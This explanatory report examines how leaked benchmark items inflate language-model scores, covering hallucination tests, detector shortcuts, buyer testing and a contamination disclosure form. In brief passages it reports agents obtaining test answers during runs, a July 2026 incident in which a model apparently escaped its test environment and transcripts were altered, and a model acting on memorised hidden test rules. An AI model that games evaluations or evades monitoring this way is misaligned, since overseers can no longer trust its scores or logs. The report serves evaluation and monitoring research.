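| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

ERNIE stays first if it would have kept more than about 65% of those answers without the leak, and comes last if it would have kept less than about 52%. The leak is large enough to have reversed the ranking, but these figures don't show whether it did. The method also misses items that a model learned in different wording or didn't recite, so the real exposure may be larger for all four models.

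Not every public test shows signs of a leak. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared models on a set of adapted olympiad problems and on a reworded version, and the scores hardly differed. Only o1-mini did worse on the reworded problems, by 4.0 points with a margin of 3.6. With 12 models tested, one such result could easily be chance, and the drop didn't change the model's rank. But rewording is a weak check, since the small Mistral model that Chai and colleagues trained on leaked questions kept its whole advantage when they reworded the questions.

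### How much of the gain reaches users

Several experiments support the idea that gains from leaked tests transfer poorly. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained versions of T5, an older and much smaller model, on nine test sets from the public leaderboard HELM Lite. The models scored well on the leaderboard but did not generalise meaningfully to a tenth set left out of training. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* describes a similar pattern in a widely used model. Training methods that raised Qwen2.5's scores on older mathematics tests failed on newly created ones.

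More recent evidence comes from coding agents. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of each drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder. Kimi still beat DeepSeek on the changed tasks, so a buyer who had relied on the original scores would have picked the better of the two.

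Leaked knowledge can also cause errors. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated the four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be lucky guesses. But in an earlier investigation by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept applying a hidden rule even after they had edited the task to contradict it, which is a faithfulness error caused by the leak. An assistant with the same fault might quote a memorised notice period even when the handbook page it was given states a different one.

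However, some of what a model learns from leaked material is ordinary skill. Spiesberger and colleagues found that reworded exercises from one Python test also helped Olmo 3 on another. GPT-5 Thinking was more accurate than o3 both on public tests of factual accuracy and on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. The public tests exaggerated its lead, but a buyer who relied on them would still have chosen the more accurate model.

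The premise therefore holds best for answers a model has memorised and for rules that exist only in the test. It is weakest when the test consists of common tasks that users also give the model.

### How buyers use scores

The interviews in *More than Marketing* give some reason to doubt that buyers rely on public scores. The researchers spoke to 19 people in September 2024 and found that a low score could rule out a model, but a high score did not guarantee its deployment. One software developer had never seen a launch decision depend on a benchmark. Another participant said he got nervous when colleagues called a model ready because of a benchmark.

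That pattern limits the harm from a leak but doesn't remove it. Suppose the company shortlists every model that scores above 70%, which includes model A but not model B, and tests the shortlist on its own questions. The company may well find that model A fails 40% of the time, but it won't learn that model B is better because it never tested model B.

Some teams would not discover even the 40%. Some deployed teams work without a benchmark set, and Pan and colleagues found that only 39% of survey respondents compared their agents with an alternative such as existing software or human work. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that an agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its users. In that case, monitoring software records the drop in use but not the reason for it.

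### Leaks in tests of hallucination

A leak could be especially misleading when the test measures hallucination. Models tend to make mistakes about facts that appeared once or never in their training text, and *RPDR* (2026), a paper on questions about obscure subjects, adds that they confuse rare facts with better-known ones. Writers of factual tests look for rare facts because famous ones are too easy, but publishing a question with its answer makes the fact less rare. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions among the ways test items spread into training data.

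Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 40% of questions about obscure people, and a benchmark publishes 1,000 of those questions. By the time the next model trains, half of them have spread so widely that it gets only 5% of that half wrong. Its rate of wrong answers on the benchmark is

$$0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 22.5\%$$

The model is still wrong 40% of the time about the obscure people the benchmark left out. Users see no change, although the test results suggest that the model invents far less than before.

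The idea that a leaked test can hide weakness in use is an inference from separate findings, and no experiment seems to test all of it. In the most direct test of any part, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (*Benchmark Inflation*, 2024) wrote new questions to match one category of TruthfulQA. They accepted the new set only after checking that three models from before TruthfulQA's release did about equally well on both sets, that the questions were similar in meaning, and that neither a trained classifier nor human readers could tell old from new. Of the 20 later models they tested, some scored up to 16 points higher on the published questions. GPT-4's gap was 11.1 points.

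For those models, the public score understated how often they would choose a false answer. The exact gaps are uncertain because the check on difficulty had margins of up to 8 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often fail TruthfulQA because they have learned falsehoods that people repeat. Since TruthfulQA doesn't test rare facts, the result supports the part of the inference about leaked tests but provides little evidence about rarity.

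SimpleQA is a more relevant example because its writers chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, but the evidence that it leaked is weaker. The research group Epoch AI ran models on a cleaned version of the test and says on its page *SimpleQA Verified* that it suspects contamination in Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Leaks during web search seem to have little effect on SimpleQA scores. Han and colleagues found that two search agents answered every question correctly when a copy of the test appeared in their results, about 7 points better than on the rest. But copies appeared for only about 1% of questions, so the effect on the whole score is under 0.1 points. Scores also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, which may mean that other pages had published the answers.

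The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that successive generations of models can answer more of the questions in fixed search tests from memory. Kimi K2.6 answered 62% of a Chinese version of BrowseComp without any search. This fits the inference, but newer models may simply recall more facts in general. Another result points the other way. ERNIE recited most of OpenBookQA but less than 0.1% of TriviaQA, a large test of factual recall.

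A proper test would compare published questions with unpublished ones of the same rarity. Artificial Analysis may be able to do this, since it published 600 questions from the original AA-Omniscience. If newer models improved more on those 600 than on the questions it kept private, that would directly support the inference.

Tests for hallucination detectors have a related fault, which can occur even if no model saw the test in training. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to tell true answers from false ones using six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Their classifier never saw the question, but it was right 68.9% of the time on TruthfulQA, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that improvement over guessing may be legitimate, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

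On HaluEval's question-answering set, which pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.973, mainly because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The HaluBench benchmark takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items from the same set. A detector that had learned to flag long answers would do very well on both benchmarks, but it would also flag nearly every reply from the company's assistant, because those replies are several sentences long.

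Namjoo and colleagues reduced the problem in TruthfulQA by deleting the pairs that most rewarded such shortcuts. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the classifier's AUC is 0.528, close to chance. The order of the options can matter too. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) warns that a near-perfect score on a truthfulness test is not reliable evidence of truthfulness on its own when the options are in their original order.

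### Other reasons a good score can mislead

A model may do well on a test and badly in use even if nothing leaked. The company can separate the causes by measuring accuracy at two points in between:

$$S_{\text{public}} - S_{\text{use}} = (S_{\text{public}} - S_{\text{fresh}}) + (S_{\text{fresh}} - S_{\text{own}}) + (S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{use}})$$

S_fresh is accuracy on new questions that closely match the public test, S_own is accuracy on the company's own questions asked one at a time, and S_use is accuracy in real conversations. Suppose model A scores 70.5% on the public test, and its S_fresh, S_own and S_use are 60%, 52% and 47%. The leak accounts for 10.5 of the 23.5 points between the public test score and accuracy in real conversations. Without the leak, the public test would still have overstated the assistant's accuracy in real conversations by 13 points.

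Scores drop from fresh questions to the company's own because the tasks differ. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles were not necessarily those people preferred on LMArena, where users compare replies. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering in which strong scores often failed to bring reliable benefits. One recurring mistake was to treat good performance with AI help as a lasting skill. Even when no test questions have leaked, a student may solve more problems with a chatbot open but have learned nothing by the time of the exam.

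Tools can affect a model's score much more than leakage does. One agent that Han and colleagues tested more than doubled its SimpleQA score when it could search the web. A company that deploys a model without the search tool used in the published test could lose far more accuracy than a leak had added. Tests without search also sometimes make a model look worse than a product that uses the same model with search.

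The last step, from single questions to real conversations, can produce a wide gap by itself. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that this can happen because models settle on an answer too early and do not recover.

Faulty grading can distort any of these measurements. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions partly because some of its reference answers were wrong, and audits of coding benchmarks found tests that rejected correct solutions. A wrong reference answer lowers the score of a model that answers correctly and raises the score of one that memorised the answer key. If a model repeats several of the key's mistakes, the key has probably leaked, unless the same mistakes are common on the web.

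Small score differences between leading models may also mean nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well. On such a test, changing the prompt can affect scores as much as a small leak.

### What a company should require

The company's best protection is a private test drawn from its own work, which need not be large to be better than a leaked public one. In the example at the start, model B's true accuracy is six points higher than model A's. If the company asked each model 200 new questions, model B would score higher about 89% of the time, even if the two models' results were independent. The public test favours model A, and adding more items with the same leaked share would make the wrong choice more likely. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant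 result, the company would need about 1,000 questions per model, or fewer if it compares the two models' answers to the same questions.

The company also has to keep the test out of vendors' training data. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), a leaderboard that tests models every day, does this by sending its questions only to services that are not allowed to train on users' data.

The company should count wrong answers and abstentions separately, which public accuracy scores don't do. Some public tests discourage abstaining. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the models it retested decline less than 1% of the time. This is a fair way to compare what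 models know, but it doesn't measure whether an assistant will admit that it doesn't know the notice period.

Someone should also check the logs of each run. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested agents that could use the web, so it blocked addresses known to expose the answers. It then had another model read the prompts, reasoning and tool calls from all 60 runs and judge whether any agent had obtained the answers anyway. The company could likewise have a model check whether its assistant opened the file of approved answers. Logs are not enough if a model gets out of its test environment. Angulo and colleagues say the transcripts had been altered in the July 2026 incident, and they recommend separate monitoring of the boundary around the test.

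### What vendors disclose about contamination

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every published score. It has four fields:

- results for each subgroup of items, such as rare and common diseases
- the harness, its limits, and the number of attempts
- the status of each of the five types of contamination
- whether the developers have published a way to generate new items

For each type of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The table adapts their example, a genetics test, and adds what the company might enter for a private test on its handbook.

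| What could reach the model | Genetics test | Private handbook test |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | Controlled: the answers are unpublished | Controlled, if the vendor can't train on the test |
| The source document | Not controlled: the case reports are public | Controlled: the handbook was never public |
| The later outcome | Unknown: nobody outside can verify the vendors' cutoffs | Not applicable |
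| The pattern of the items | Not controlled | Not controlled, unless the company also reports scores on altered questions |
| Answers acquired during the test | Unknown: nobody monitored the boundary | Unknown, unless the company checks the logs and monitors the boundary |

An evaluator who enters "unknown" should say whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the vendor is withholding the information. A buyer can do something about the last two. The form's weakness is that evaluators fill it in themselves, and outsiders usually can't verify the entries.

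Vendors and evaluators publish little of this information. The researchers' audit began with 41 documents, 38 of which met their criteria. No document addressed all five types. Only 39% of the 38 gave results by subgroup, 13% fully described the harness and attempts, and 5% fully described a safeguard against leaked items. Of the 21 whose tests gave the model some way to obtain answers during the run, one fully described a safeguard against it. System cards, which buyers are most likely to see, disclosed the least.

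To measure how far the audit's two coders agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the eight things they coded, a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. When one coder repeated some of the work, agreement between the two rounds was 0.84.

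Kappa can be low even when coders usually agree. If two coders each mark 90% of documents "absent" at random, they agree 82% of the time by chance, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero. This explains the zeros for source documents and item patterns, which hardly any document mentioned. It doesn't explain the disagreements over subgroup results and acquired answers, where agreement was poor even on a measure that allows for the imbalance between "absent" and "present". The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, especially for those two categories. The finding that no document covered all five types is much more reliable, because it would change only if the coders had overlooked several safeguards in the same document.
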